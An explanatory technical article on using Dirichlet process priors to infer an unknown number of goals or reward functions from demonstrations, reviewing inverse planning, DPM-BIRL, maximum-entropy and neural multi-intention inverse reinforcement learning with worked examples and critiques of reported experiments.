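# Bayesian nonparametric priors for inferring an unbounded number of goals

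## Goals as reward functions, and a prior that leaves their number open

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. Cognitive scientists study how people do this, and engineers build it into robots and software that learn from people or work beside them. In most formal models, the observer starts with a list of candidate goals and uses the agent's behaviour to decide among them. Bayesian nonparametric priors remove the need for the list. They are probability distributions that put no upper limit on the number of groups in a data set. Statisticians developed the best known of them, the Dirichlet process, in the 1970s. An observer who uses such a prior can conclude that a new piece of behaviour serves a different goal from any behaviour seen so far.

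An observer often does not know beforehand how many goals there are. A researcher who records fifty car journeys through a town does not know how many destinations the drivers had between them. A robot that watches someone clear a kitchen does not know how many stages the person has divided the job into. Both have to infer the number of goals along with the goals themselves.

The prior covers only the grouping of behaviour by goal. The observer also needs a model of how an agent with a given goal acts, usually one from planning theory.

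### Inverting a model of planning

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent's situation. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function represents the agent's goal by scoring states or actions, and the agent's problem is to choose actions that make the total reward as high as possible. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less. For example, if the agent's goal is to reach the station, the state "at the station" gets a high score and other states get low ones.

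For a given reward function R, every action in every state has a Q-value. This is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes the action now and acts as well as possible from then on:

Q*(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, the sum runs over all next states s′, and V*(s′) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from s′. Computing Q-values requires solving the planning problem, which takes most of the computation in what follows.

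*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) applies this method to an agent in a maze 17 squares wide and 9 high. Until the agent reaches its goal, a step north, south, east or west has the same cost as standing still, and a diagonal step has √2 times that cost. A rational agent therefore takes the shortest path to its goal.

Real agents do not always take the best action, so the models add noise. The softmax likelihood makes better actions exponentially more probable:

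P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, b))

The sum runs over all actions b available in state s, and β expresses how reliably the agent picks the best one. If the state has two actions whose Q-values differ by 1, an agent with β = 0 chooses between them at random. It takes the better action 73% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 2, and more than 99% with β = 5.

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions taken in them. Its likelihood under a reward function is the product of the likelihoods of its steps, so small differences build up quickly: if each of ten steps is twice as probable under one goal as under another, the whole demonstration favours the first goal by a factor of 1,024. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, spelled out what the product takes for granted. The demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward,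 and its way of choosing actions does not change with time or with what has happened earlier. (They write α for the agent's reliability. In what follows that is β, and α has a different job.)

Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards, from actions to goals:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

In machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the reward function that explains observed behaviour. Baker and colleagues call this inverse planning, and they tested it on people. They told 16 participants that they would watch aliens, each moving toward a goal in a maze, with the possible goals marked A, B and C. Each of the 99 different animations paused partway, and participants chose the most likely goal and rated the others against it.

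Two of the mazes show what planning adds to the inference. In both, the agent walked around a wall that stood between it and the goals. When the wall was solid, participants gave A and B similar probabilities until the agent had passed it, because the shortest paths to both ran the same way. When the wall had a gap, they gave B a much lower probability while the agent was still on its way around, since an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap. The agent took the same path in both mazes, so a model has to plan to account for the route it could have taken through the gap.

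Baker and colleagues also tested one version of the model in which the agent could switch goals after any action, and another in which it could pursue a subgoal, an intermediate target on the way to the final one. The goal-switching version matched people's judgments best in two of the three experiments, and the subgoal version did in the third.

### What a fixed goal set leaves out

All these versions assume a fixed goal set, meaning a list of candidate goals, or a number of them, chosen before seeing any data. In the first experiment, the final goal was always one of three marked squares, and an agent in the subgoal version had at most one subgoal. The restriction was harmless there because the instructions gave participants the same list of candidate goals.

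Ramachandran and Amir's model fixes the number of goals at one, but in a less obvious way. They place a prior over whole reward functions, written as one number per state, so the goal doesn't have to come from a fixed list. There are infinitely many of these functions, and often several fit the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir mention that their method can use evidence from several experts, but their likelihood contains a single reward function, so several experts help only if they all want the same thing. If two drivers were headed for opposite ends of town, the method would treat them as one driver and infer a single posterior for both.

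Goal recognition, the branch of AI that identifies an agent's goal from part of its behaviour, still typically starts from a list of candidates. In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) assume "a finite set of candidate goals", collect demonstrations for each, and train one policy (a rule for choosing actions) per goal. Given a new partial trajectory, they score each policy by how closely its actions match the observed ones and report the goal with the best score. The method does not assume that the agent behaves optimally, an advance for modelling people, who have habits and take detours, but it still requires the list. Their tests used up to six candidate goals in a small grid world and up to four for a simulated robot arm. With six candidates, the method would have given an agent heading for a seventh goal one of the six labels.

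Bayes' rule has the same effect in a probabilistic model. The candidates' probabilities must add up to one, so if the true goal is missing from the list, the listed goals receive all of the probability. The error carries over into forecasts. Baker and colleagues predict an agent's next action by averaging over the goals in proportion to their posterior probability, so a goal missing from the list contributes nothing to the prediction.

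The traditional approach is to fit several models, each with a different number of goals, and choose among them with a criterion that rewards fit and penalises complexity. *A tutorial on Bayesian nonparametric models* (Gershman and Blei, 2012) describes the alternative of fitting one model in which the number of groups is unknown and included in the posterior distribution. Its examples come from psychology, such as sorting response times by the mental process behind them, but the mathematics does not depend on what the groups are.

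### The Dirichlet process

The Dirichlet process is a probability distribution over probability distributions. In goal inference, each draw from it describes a possible set of goals in a population and how common each one is. The process is defined by a base distribution H, from which each new goal is drawn, and a positive concentration parameter α, which sets how readily new goals appear. H might be uniform over the squares of a maze, or a normal distribution for each entry of a reward function.

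Teh, in *Dirichlet Process*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the formal definition. Cut the space of possible goals into any finite number of regions A₁, …, Aᵣ. A random distribution G follows a Dirichlet process with parameters α and H if the probabilities it gives to the regions always satisfy

(G(A₁), …, G(Aᵣ)) ~ Dirichlet(αH(A₁), …, αH(Aᵣ))

where the Dirichlet distribution on the right is a standard distribution over proportions that add up to one. On average, G gives each region the probability that H gives it. The variance is H(A)(1 − H(A))/(α + 1), so a large α keeps G close to H and a small one lets it stray. Take a region to which H gives probability 0.2. With α = 1 the standard deviation of G's probability for it is 0.28, and with α = 100 it is 0.04.

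Every draw G puts all its probability on countably many separate points, even when H is smooth. Teh explains this with a stick-breaking construction. It starts with a stick of length 1 and breaks off a random fraction, which averages 1/(1 + α). The length of that piece is the first goal's probability under G, and the goal itself is drawn from H. The construction then breaks a random fraction off what remains, draws another goal from H, and continues forever. With α = 1, the pieces have average lengths of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

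If every demonstrator drew a goal directly from the smooth distribution H, no two would ever share one, because independent draws from a smooth distribution never coincide. Two draws from G often coincide, which is the property we want for goals. Observations that share a goal form a cluster. The infinite number of possible goals is not a problem because a finite data set uses only finitely many.

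### The restaurant rule

Nobody needs to write down the infinite distribution G in order to use the process. Averaging over G leaves a simple rule for assigning observations to clusters, which statisticians call the Chinese restaurant process. Customers enter a restaurant with infinitely many tables. Each one joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already sitting there, or takes a new table with probability proportional to α. If n observations have arrived and nₖ of them belong to cluster k, then for the next observation

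P(join cluster k) = nₖ / (n + α)  and  P(start a new cluster) = α / (n + α)

An observation can be a whole demonstration or a single step within one, depending on whether the modeller wants to sort demonstrators or divide up one person's behaviour. Each new cluster receives a new goal drawn from H.

The rule makes large clusters grow faster. Using it means assuming that a few goals are common and many are rare, which is plausible for destinations in a town but less so for ten assembly jobs that a factory has divided equally. The assumption matters most when data are scarce. According to Gershman and Blei, the psychologist John Anderson independently arrived at the same distribution in 1991 as part of a theory of how people form categories.

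Described as a queue, the process seems to depend on who comes first. It does not. The probability of a complete assignment of N observations to K clusters is

αᴷ × ∏ (Nₖ − 1)! / ∏ (i − 1 + α)

with the upper product running over the clusters, whose sizes are Nₖ, and the lower one over the observations i = 1, …, N. Only the number and sizes of the clusters appear in it. Suppose that α = 1 and that three demonstrations share one goal while a fourth has another. If the odd one comes last, the rule gives 1 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. If it comes second, the result is 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. This property is exchangeability: the order of the observations does not change their probability. It suits a pile of demonstrations from separate people. It suits the successive steps of one person's errand less well, because there the order carries information about what the person is doing.

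The rule also fixes how many clusters to expect before seeing what the observations look like. After i observations, the next one starts a new cluster with probability α/(α + i), however many clusters there are already. The expected number of clusters among N observations is therefore the sum of α/(α + i) for i from 0 to N − 1:

| Concentration α | 10 observations | 100 observations | 1,000 observations |
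|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 15.7 | 27.0 |

The expected number of clusters grows logarithmically with the number of observations. With α = 1, each tenfold increase in the data adds about 2.3 clusters. Teh gives the approximation α log(1 + N/α), which is 6.9 for α = 1 and 1,000 observations, a little under the exact value. The number of clusters varies widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 in the same case. A modeller who has no firm view of α can put a prior on it and infer it with everything else.

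### A fifth demonstration

The restaurant rule and a likelihood together form a full model of the data, called a Dirichlet process mixture model. If α = 1 and three of the first four demonstrations went to goal A and one went to goal B, the fifth has prior probability 3/5 of going to A, 1/5 of going to B and 1/5 of going to a new goal.

The fifth demonstration fits neither goal, with a likelihood of 0.01 under both A and B. A new goal could be any goal that the base distribution can supply, so the observer averages the likelihood over that distribution. Suppose the average is 0.1. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.006 for A, 0.002 for B and 0.02 for a new goal. Dividing by their total, 0.028, gives probabilities of about 21% for A, 7% for B and 71% for a new goal.

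An observer who considers only goals A and B, weighted by the same counts, gives them prior probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. Because the likelihoods are equal, the posterior probability of A is also 3/4. This posterior does not show that both goals were poor explanations.

The 71% probability of a new goal depends on α. With α = 0.1, the weights become 0.03 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.01 for a new goal, so the probability of a new goal drops to 20%. With α = 10, it rises to 96%. Four or five demonstrations are too few to outweigh the choice of α.

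The base distribution H matters just as much, because the likelihood of a new goal is averaged over it. Suppose H spreads its probability evenly over 50 locations, and the fifth demonstration has a likelihood of 0.9 under one of them and practically zero under the other 49. The average is 0.9/50, or 0.018. With α = 1, a new goal gets a probability of 31%, although one of the 50 locations explains the demonstration 90 times better than A does. A vague base distribution therefore makes new goals less probable. This penalty is often sensible, since with enough locations to choose from, one will fit almost any path. But its size depends on how widely the modeller spreads H, so a modeller who broadens H to be open-minded will find fewer goals.

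### Gibbs sampling in three steps

The example treated the first four assignments as known, but in practice the observer must infer all the assignments and the goals together. Ten observations can be grouped in 115,975 ways and twenty in about 52 trillion, so researchers approximate the posterior by sampling. *Markov Chain Sampling Methods for Dirichlet Process Mixture Models* (Neal, 2000) describes the common procedures. Most of them build on Gibbs sampling, which redraws one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. Neal's second algorithm starts from any grouping and runs as follows.

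1. Take one observation out of its cluster. If it was the only member, delete the cluster and its goal.
2. Give the observation a new assignment, at random, with weights that follow the fifth-demonstration calculation: for each existing goal, the number of other observations assigned to it times the likelihood under it, and for a new goal, α times the likelihood averaged over H. If the draw falls on a new goal, choose that goal from the ones that could explain this observation, in proportion to how well they do so and how probable H makes them.
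3. After every observation has had its turn, redraw each goal in the light of all the observations now assigned to it. Then start again.

Exchangeability justifies the second step. The restaurant rule gives probabilities for the last customer to arrive, and since order does not matter, the sampler can treat any observation as the last. Clusters appear and disappear during the sweeps. Over many sweeps, the fraction that end with three clusters estimates the posterior probability of three goals.

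When goals are reward functions, two of these steps become hard. The third step is inverse reinforcement learning itself, done separately for every cluster on every sweep. Each reward function the sampler tries has its own Q-values, and computing them from scratch means solving the planning problem again. Ramachandran and Amir reduced the computation for a single reward function by moving through the space of rewards in small steps and keeping the current best policy in memory. A small change in the reward usually changes the best policy little or not at all, so a few rounds of adjustment are enough to update it.

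The second step needs the average likelihood over H. A formula gives this average for some convenient pairs of prior and likelihood, called conjugate, but there is none for the softmax likelihood, which has a planning problem inside it. Neal explains why it doesn't work to draw a handful of goals from H and average over those instead. Most goals drawn at random explain a given observation badly, so the estimated average is usually too low and the sampler rarely opens a new cluster. When it does open one around a goal that fits, the next sweep is likely to remove it, because the sampler discards that goal before it redraws the assignment, and a new handful from H seldom contains another that fits. The sampler settles on the wrong distribution, however long it runs. Neal's own algorithms avoid the problem without computing the average. In the simplest, the sampler draws a proposed assignment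 from the restaurant rule, with a goal from H if the proposal is a new cluster, then accepts or rejects it according to how the likelihoods compare.

### Two senses of "nonparametric"

The word "nonparametric" has a second use in inverse reinforcement learning that is easy to confuse with the first. In statistics, the term covers any model whose number of parameters can grow with the data. Orbanz and Teh (2010) give two popular examples. In a Dirichlet process mixture, the number of clusters adapts to the data. In regression with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, the curve becomes more detailed as the sample grows.

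*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) models the reward with a Gaussian process. Many earlier methods represented the reward as a weighted sum of features of the situation, such as a car's speed or the presence of a police car nearby. A weighted sum of these features cannot capture a driver who is happy to go fast except near the police, because the value of speed then depends on another feature. A Gaussian process lets the reward be a nonlinear function of the features, and the same calculation estimates how much each feature matters. In one test on a simulated highway, the demonstrator avoided driving above a set speed near police cars.

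The method's flexibility lies in the form of a single reward function. The method anchors that function at a set of points in feature space, and on their poster Levine and colleagues suggest using the points that the demonstrations visited. More demonstrations can therefore add anchor points and shape the function more finely, but the method still learns only one function. If the data included a second driver who wanted to reach an exit as fast as possible, regardless of police, the method would fit a single reward to both drivers. A Dirichlet process prior could assign the two drivers to separate clusters, each with its own reward function, which could be as simple as a weighted sum.

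## Many demonstrators with different rewards: the mixture model of Choi and Kim

Suppose an observer has recordings of many people and does not know which of them wanted the same thing. Inferring one reward function from all the recordings gives a compromise that may describe nobody. Inferring a separate reward function from each recording ignores evidence from the others, and a single trip through a town leaves most of the reward function undetermined. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, estimated a reward for each demonstration but gave all the rewards a common prior, so that each demonstration also helps to estimate the others' rewards. Their method does not sort the demonstrations into groups that share a reward.

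Sorting the demonstrations by reward function is circular. Two demonstrations belong together if one reward function explains both, but inferring that reward function requires knowing which demonstrations it produced.

### Clustering with the number supplied

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, broke the circle with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard procedure that alternates between guessing the groups and fitting a model to each. The user supplies K, the largest number of intentions the data might contain. Each cluster j starts with a random reward function and a random share ρⱼ of the population. The first half of each round computes the probability that demonstration i belongs to cluster j:

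zᵢⱼ ∝ ρⱼ × ∏ πⱼ(a | s)

Here πⱼ(a | s) is the softmax probability of action a in state s under cluster j's reward function, and the product runs over the steps of the demonstration. The second half sets each ρⱼ to the average of its zᵢⱼ and refits the cluster's reward function, weighting each demonstration by its probability of belonging to the cluster.

In one test, two experts crossed a 5×5 grid to reach a goal. One walked around the puddles, and the other ignored them. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues pooled 12 demonstrations, five from one expert and seven from the other, and set K to 5. The algorithm separated the experts, but it returned five clusters with only two distinct policies among them. K therefore works as an upper limit only if somebody merges the duplicate clusters afterwards.

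For a new demonstrator, they compute the probability of each cluster with Bayes' rule, average the clusters' reward functions weighted by those probabilities, and plan for the average. Averaging makes sense because a policy's expected total reward under an uncertain reward function equals its total under the averaged one. They tested this on a simulated highway where a person drove in four styles. In the "Safe" style the driver avoided other cars and stayed on the road, in the "Student" style the driver avoided cars but did not mind leaving the road, and in the other two the driver hit as many cars as possible. With K = 6, an apprentice that had clustered the earlier drives imitated a new Student drive better than either an apprentice that learned from the new drive alone or one that pooled all the drives. For a driver with a fifth style, however, the method would have planned for a blend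 of the rewards it had already learned.

### A reward function at every table

Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, removed K. Their model, DPM-BIRL, puts a Dirichlet process prior on the reward functions behind a collection of M trajectories. It describes the collection as the product of three steps:

1. The restaurant rule assigns each trajectory Xₘ to a cluster cₘ.
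2. Each cluster k receives a reward function rₖ from the base distribution. The reward function is a list of weights on features of the situation, and each weight comes independently from a normal distribution.
3. The demonstrator of trajectory m acts according to the softmax likelihood, with the reward function of cluster cₘ.

In the restaurant analogy, each table has a reward function that everyone who sits there shares. The model assigns a demonstrator one reward function for a whole trajectory, so it does not fit a driver who sets out for the office and turns back for a forgotten key. Handling such cases requires dividing the trajectory into parts.

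The posterior probability of a grouping c with its reward functions has two factors:

P(c, r₁, …, r_K | X) ∝ P(c | α) × ∏ [ P(rₖ) × ∏ P(Xₘ | rₖ) ]

The outer product runs over the clusters and the inner product over the trajectories in each. P(c | α) is the probability of the whole grouping under the restaurant rule. Adding a cluster improves the fit to some trajectories, but it usually lowers P(c | α), and it always introduces another reward function that has to be probable under the base distribution. K is the number of occupied tables, which changes as the sampler runs.

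### The assignment update

The sampler alternates between updating the assignments and updating the reward functions. For assignments, it uses the simplest of Neal's algorithms. It draws a proposed cluster for trajectory m from the restaurant rule, with a reward function from the base distribution if the cluster is new, and moves the trajectory there with probability

min{ 1, P(Xₘ | r*) / P(Xₘ | r) }

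where r* is the proposed cluster's reward function and r the current one. Cluster sizes do not appear in this ratio because the restaurant rule has already taken them into account in making the proposal. A move to a reward function that explains the trajectory better always succeeds, and a move to one that explains it half as well succeeds half the time.

The update is correct in the long run, but it can be slow to discover a new goal. Suppose again that α = 1 and that the base distribution covers 50 locations, only one of which explains the fifth demonstration well (a likelihood of 0.9, against 0.01 under goals A and B). The sampler proposes a new cluster one time in five and draws the right location for it one time in 50, so with the other demonstrations held in place it needs 250 attempts on average to open the cluster. Once the cluster is open, the sampler proposes a return to A or B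 four times in five and accepts it one time in 90, so the cluster lasts for about 112 attempts. The new goal's long-run share is therefore 31%, which agrees with the exact calculation, but a run of 100 sweeps would more likely than not miss it. Discovery is easier with continuous reward functions, because a newly drawn one only has to explain the demonstration about as well as the current one does, and it can improve afterwards.

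### The reward update

That improvement comes from the other update, in which the sampler changes the reward function of each cluster in turn. Let f(r) be the prior probability of a reward function r times the likelihood of all the trajectories in the cluster under it. The sampler proposes

r* = r + (τ²/2) ∇log f(r) + τε

where ∇log f(r) is the direction in which the posterior rises fastest, ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution, and τ sets the step size. The gradient pushes the proposal toward reward functions that explain the cluster better. The noise keeps the sampler exploring, so that it does not simply climb to the nearest peak and stay there.

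Drifting uphill would bias the sample, because the sampler is more likely to propose some moves than their reverses. The acceptance probability corrects for this:

min{ 1, f(r*) g(r*, r) / ( f(r) g(r, r*) ) }

Here g(x, y) is the probability density of proposing y from x. Statisticians call this scheme a Langevin algorithm, and it usually needs fewer steps than a random walk.

DPM-BIRL also needs less planning than EM because it takes one gradient step per cluster, whereas EM solves a full inverse reinforcement learning problem for every cluster in every round. With ten trajectories for each of three reward functions, Choi and Kim's sampler converged in much less computing time than EM. Researchers still use the basic design. For example, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) combines restaurant-rule assignments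 with sampled reward weights.

### The next demonstrator

After grouping M trajectories, the model gives a prior for the reward function of trajectory M + 1:

P(r) = α/(α + M) × H(r) + Σ nₖ/(α + M) × [r = rₖ]

The bracket denotes a distribution with all its mass on rₖ, and nₖ is the number of trajectories in cluster k. The first term covers reward functions that none of the M earlier demonstrators had. With α = 1, its weight is 10% after nine trajectories and 1% after 99.

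This weight depends only on M and α. If nine people have gone to nine different places, most observers would expect the tenth to go somewhere new, but with α fixed at 1 the model gives a new destination a probability of only 10%. Putting a prior on α corrects this, since nine separate clusters are evidence for a large α.

To infer the new demonstrator's reward function, one would normally run the sampler again with the new trajectory included. Choi and Kim avoid further sampling by replacing the base distribution H in the formula with a single point, the most probable reward function r̂ given the prior and the new trajectory alone. Their estimate is a weighted average of r̂ and the reward functions already found.

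The shortcut makes new goals look more probable than they are under the full model. In the example with 50 locations, r̂ is the one location that fits, so the shortcut gives the new goal a likelihood of 0.9 instead of the average over H, which is 0.018. This raises the new goal's probability from 31% to 96%. The shortcut removes most of the penalty that a vague base distribution puts on new goals. An assistant that used it to decide when a person was doing something unfamiliar would reach that conclusion too often.

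### Three drivers on a highway

Choi and Kim compared their model with the EM method and with a baseline that infers a reward function from each trajectory separately. They scored each method by its value loss, which is how much less reward the inferred policy earns than the optimal policy under the demonstrator's true reward function.

Their first test used an 8×8 grid in which moves failed 20% of the time. The grid had 16 regions of four squares, and each region had a nonzero reward with probability 0.2. Three such reward functions generated trajectories of 40 steps. With few trajectories per reward function, both clustering methods did about as well as the separate baseline, because they had too little data to group the trajectories correctly. With more trajectories, both beat the baseline, and DPM-BIRL beat EM whether EM was limited to 3, 6 or 9 clusters.

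The true number was 3, so EM lost even when the user had supplied the right answer. The highway experiment shows the same thing more clearly. Three simulated drivers shared a three-lane road with slower cars. One liked to go fast in the left lane without hitting anybody, another did the same in the right lane, and the third preferred to go slower and hit other cars. Each supplied three trajectories. The results are averages over ten data sets, with standard errors for the value loss:

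| Method | Clusters found | Agreement with true groups (F-score) | Value loss | Value loss on new trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate inference | – | – | 0.52 ± 0.05 | 0.41 |
| EM, limit 3 | 2.2 | 0.80 | 4.53 ± 0.96 | 4.14 |
| EM, limit 6 | 3.1 | 0.96 | 0.89 ± 0.57 | 0.82 |
| DPM-BIRL, uniform prior | 3.3 | 0.98 | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 0.32 |
| DPM-BIRL, normal prior | 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.36 ± 0.05 | 0.30 |

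EM with the correct limit found only 2.2 clusters on average, because it often settled on a solution that put two drivers in the same group. Spare clusters helped it escape such solutions, and with a limit of 6 it found 3.1 clusters, the same number as DPM-BIRL with a normal prior. Its value loss was still higher, at 0.89 compared with 0.35, but the standard error of 0.57 is larger than that gap. The experiment is therefore good evidence that EM gets stuck when it has no spare clusters, and weak evidence that leaving the number of clusters open is better than setting a generous limit. The comparison with separate inference is firmer, where grouping the trajectories reduced the loss from 0.52 to 0.35.

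The count of about three clusters is limited evidence for the model, because at α = 1 the restaurant rule gives an expected 2.8 clusters among nine observations without any driving data. The F-scores are better evidence, since the prior does not favour grouping any particular trajectories together and so cannot produce a correct grouping by itself.

Each new trajectory also came from one of the three drivers in the original data, so the highway experiment never tested whether the model could recognise a new reward function.

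### Four ways to play Mario

In the third experiment, the demonstrators played a simulated version of the video game *Mario Bros*. All of them tried to reach the end of the level, but in different styles. The expert collected coins and killed enemies, the coin collector avoided killing, the enemy killer avoided coins, and a player called speedy Gonzales avoided both. Each played three times. The game has too many states for exact planning, and Choi and Kim had a simulator but no table of transition probabilities, so they used an inverse reinforcement learning method that works from simulated play.

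DPM-BIRL sorted the 12 trajectories into five clusters. The table lists who ended up in each one, the reward weights for the two features that separate the styles, and what a simulated player with those rewards did on average over 20 random levels:

| Cluster | Trajectories | Weight on killing | Weight on coins | Enemies killed | Coins collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 expert, 1 coin collector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.10 | 21.60 |
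| 2 | 2 coin collector | −0.81 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 21.55 |
| 3 | 2 enemy killer | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.80 | 7.55 |
| 4 | 1 enemy killer | 1.00 | −0.42 | 1.90 | 7.85 |
| 5 | 3 speedy Gonzales | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.55 | 6.75 |

Choi and Kim count one mistake, the coin collector's trajectory that joined the expert's cluster. But the model also split the enemy killer's three trajectories between clusters 3 and 4, so four players produced five clusters. The reward functions of these two clusters put the same weight on killing enemies and a negative weight on coins, −1.00 in one and −0.42 in the other. The resulting players collect almost the same number of coins but kill different numbers of enemies. If a goal is something like "kill enemies and leave the coins", clusters 3 and 4 share one goal, but the model treats them as two because any difference between reward functions separates clusters.

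Of the 12 pairs of trajectories from the same player, DPM-BIRL kept 8 together. EM also kept 8 together, whether limited to 4 clusters or 8, even though Choi and Kim restarted it 100 times to avoid bad solutions. But DPM-BIRL put only 3 pairs of trajectories by different players in the same cluster, while each version of EM put 13 there. Both versions of EM used only three clusters. The nonparametric model separated more of the players, but one drawback was an extra cluster.

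### Maximum-entropy versions

The softmax likelihood scores a trajectory one action at a time, so it can give equally good trajectories different probabilities. Suppose that three routes to the station are equally good. Turning left at the first junction leads onto route A, and turning right leads to a second junction where routes B and C divide. A softmax agent is equally likely to turn either way at each junction, so it takes route A half the time and routes B and C a quarter of the time each, only because route A has fewer junctions.

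In a deterministic world, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning gives each whole trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so each of the three routes gets a third. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, combined this likelihood with the restaurant rule. Like EM, their algorithm splits each demonstration among clusters by probability, but it always reserves some probability, in proportion to α, for a new cluster. Each round, it takes one gradient step on each reward function, and a resampling step removes clusters with very little probability to keep the number of planning problems manageable.

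They reported that, on the 8×8 grid, their algorithm found the correct number of clusters after an average of 7 iterations, compared with 13 for DPM-BIRL. The test is weaker than it sounds because they generated only one trajectory for each of three reward functions, so each trajectory belonged in its own cluster and none had to be grouped. An iteration also involves different work in the two algorithms.

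Their driving experiments used 50 demonstrations on a simulated five-lane road, 25 from an aggressive driver who cut in front of other cars and 25 from an evasive driver who kept away from them. A single reward function produced a driver that was neither aggressive nor evasive. A version of the algorithm with the number of clusters fixed at two, the true number, often put all 50 demonstrations in one cluster and stayed there. The version without a fixed number began with many clusters and reduced them to two in fewer than 20 iterations. As in Choi and Kim's highway results, allowing extra clusters early in the search helps even when the final number is known.

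Rajasekaran and colleagues then repeated the experiment with robot cars in a physics simulator, again with 25 demonstrations of each style. They expected two clusters and found five, with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 demonstrations. The two large clusters matched the two styles. They attributed the other ten demonstrations to inconsistent behavior by the controller that generated the driving, and considered it an advantage that the algorithm had set these aside. This is reasonable for learning the main styles, but five was the wrong number of styles, and only someone who already knew the answer could have dismissed the three small clusters. They used α = 3, and under the restaurant rule alone, this gives an expected nine or so clusters among 50 observations. Statisticians have also proved that Dirichlet process mixtures can keep producing surplus clusters however much data they receive.

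Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, combined clustering and reward inference in one optimisation problem. For each cluster, the method looks for the highest-entropy (least committed) trajectory distribution that matches the average features of the cluster's demonstrations. It also looks for cluster shares with the lowest entropy, which favours few clusters because two clusters with equal shares have an entropy of 0.69 and a single cluster has an entropy of zero. Arora and colleagues describe the method as an integration of the Dirichlet process, but the preference for few clusters comes from this entropy term. The final problem does not contain α, and the restaurant rule plays no direct part.

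Arora and colleagues had visited a vegetable-processing shed and noticed that workers sorted onions in two ways. Some picked up each onion and inspected it. Others rolled the onions under their hands and removed the ones that looked bad, which was faster but less accurate. The researchers programmed a simulated robot arm to demonstrate both techniques, and a learner inferred the reward functions. The learner's value loss was lower than DPM-BIRL's at every amount of data and much lower than EM's. It found two clusters in most runs and only one cluster in a few.

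The improvement was smaller when the learned reward functions controlled the sorting. Out of 12 blemished onions, the demonstrator removed 4 by inspecting and 8 by rolling. The new method removed 3 and 6, and DPM-BIRL removed 2 and 5. A difference of one onion per technique is slight evidence of improvement. With the inspecting technique, the learned behaviour sometimes got stuck picking up and putting down the same onion, because the inferred reward function did too little to discourage it.

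These methods count distinct reward functions, and people with the same purpose can have different ones. All the onion sorters wanted the blemished onions off the belt, but they formed two clusters because they worked in two ways. These appear as separate reward functions because the features include whether the worker judges several onions at once. With fewer features, the method might find only one.

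### Neural reward functions

All these models describe a reward function as a weighted sum of features chosen by the modeller. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) replaced the sum with a neural network. Its lower layers turn the raw features of a state into a new set of features that all the demonstrators share. Each intention has its own small linear output, or head, on top of these layers. When the restaurant rule opens a new cluster, the network adds a head with random initial weights.

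Sampling from the posterior over the weights of a deep network is very slow, so Bighashdel and colleagues sample only the assignments and fit the weights by gradient steps. One version of their algorithm draws each assignment from its full posterior. The other proposes an assignment from the restaurant rule and accepts or rejects it by the likelihood ratio, as DPM-BIRL does. Both versions produce a single estimate of each reward function, without the measure of uncertainty that Choi and Kim's sampler provides.

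They tested both versions in Choi and Kim's grid world and in two larger worlds of 32×32 squares, where the reward depended on combinations of nearby coloured objects. Both had a lower value loss than EM and DPM-BIRL, and the margin was widest in the larger worlds. Much of that margin must come from the network, because no weighted sum of the raw features could represent those rewards.

Another of their experiments isolates the contribution of the prior because, unlike the comparisons with EM, it changes only how the number of clusters is set. They kept the same network and training method but set α to zero and fixed the number of heads at 2 or 5, then varied the true number of reward functions from one to six. The fixed versions did worse when they had too few heads or too many. The versions that left the number open were less sensitive to the true number of reward functions.

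The modeller still has to choose α. With three true reward functions and 16 demonstrations of each, the best results came from values of α between 0.5 and 1. Smaller values produced too few intentions and larger values too many, and the value loss rose in both cases. For 48 demonstrations, the expected number of clusters under the restaurant rule is 2.9 at α = 0.5 and 4.5 at α = 1. The prior mean was therefore already roughly right at the best settings, which suggests that choosing α required some of the knowledge formerly needed to choose K. A wrong α is still less damaging than a wrong K, because enough data can override it.

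Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cluster demonstrations by behavior instead of by reward. They argue that Bayesian nonparametric methods need too much computation for continuous states and actions, and that when a method groups demonstrations and infers rewards together, it is hard to tell which of the two steps has failed. They train a neural network to represent similar trajectories by nearby points, divide the points into communities without fixing their number in advance, and then infer a reward function for each community. They obtained better clusters and rewards than Ess-InfoGAIL, a neural method that fixes the number of modes beforehand. They tested Ess-InfoGAIL with 3, 6 and 12 modes, including cases where this differed from the true number.

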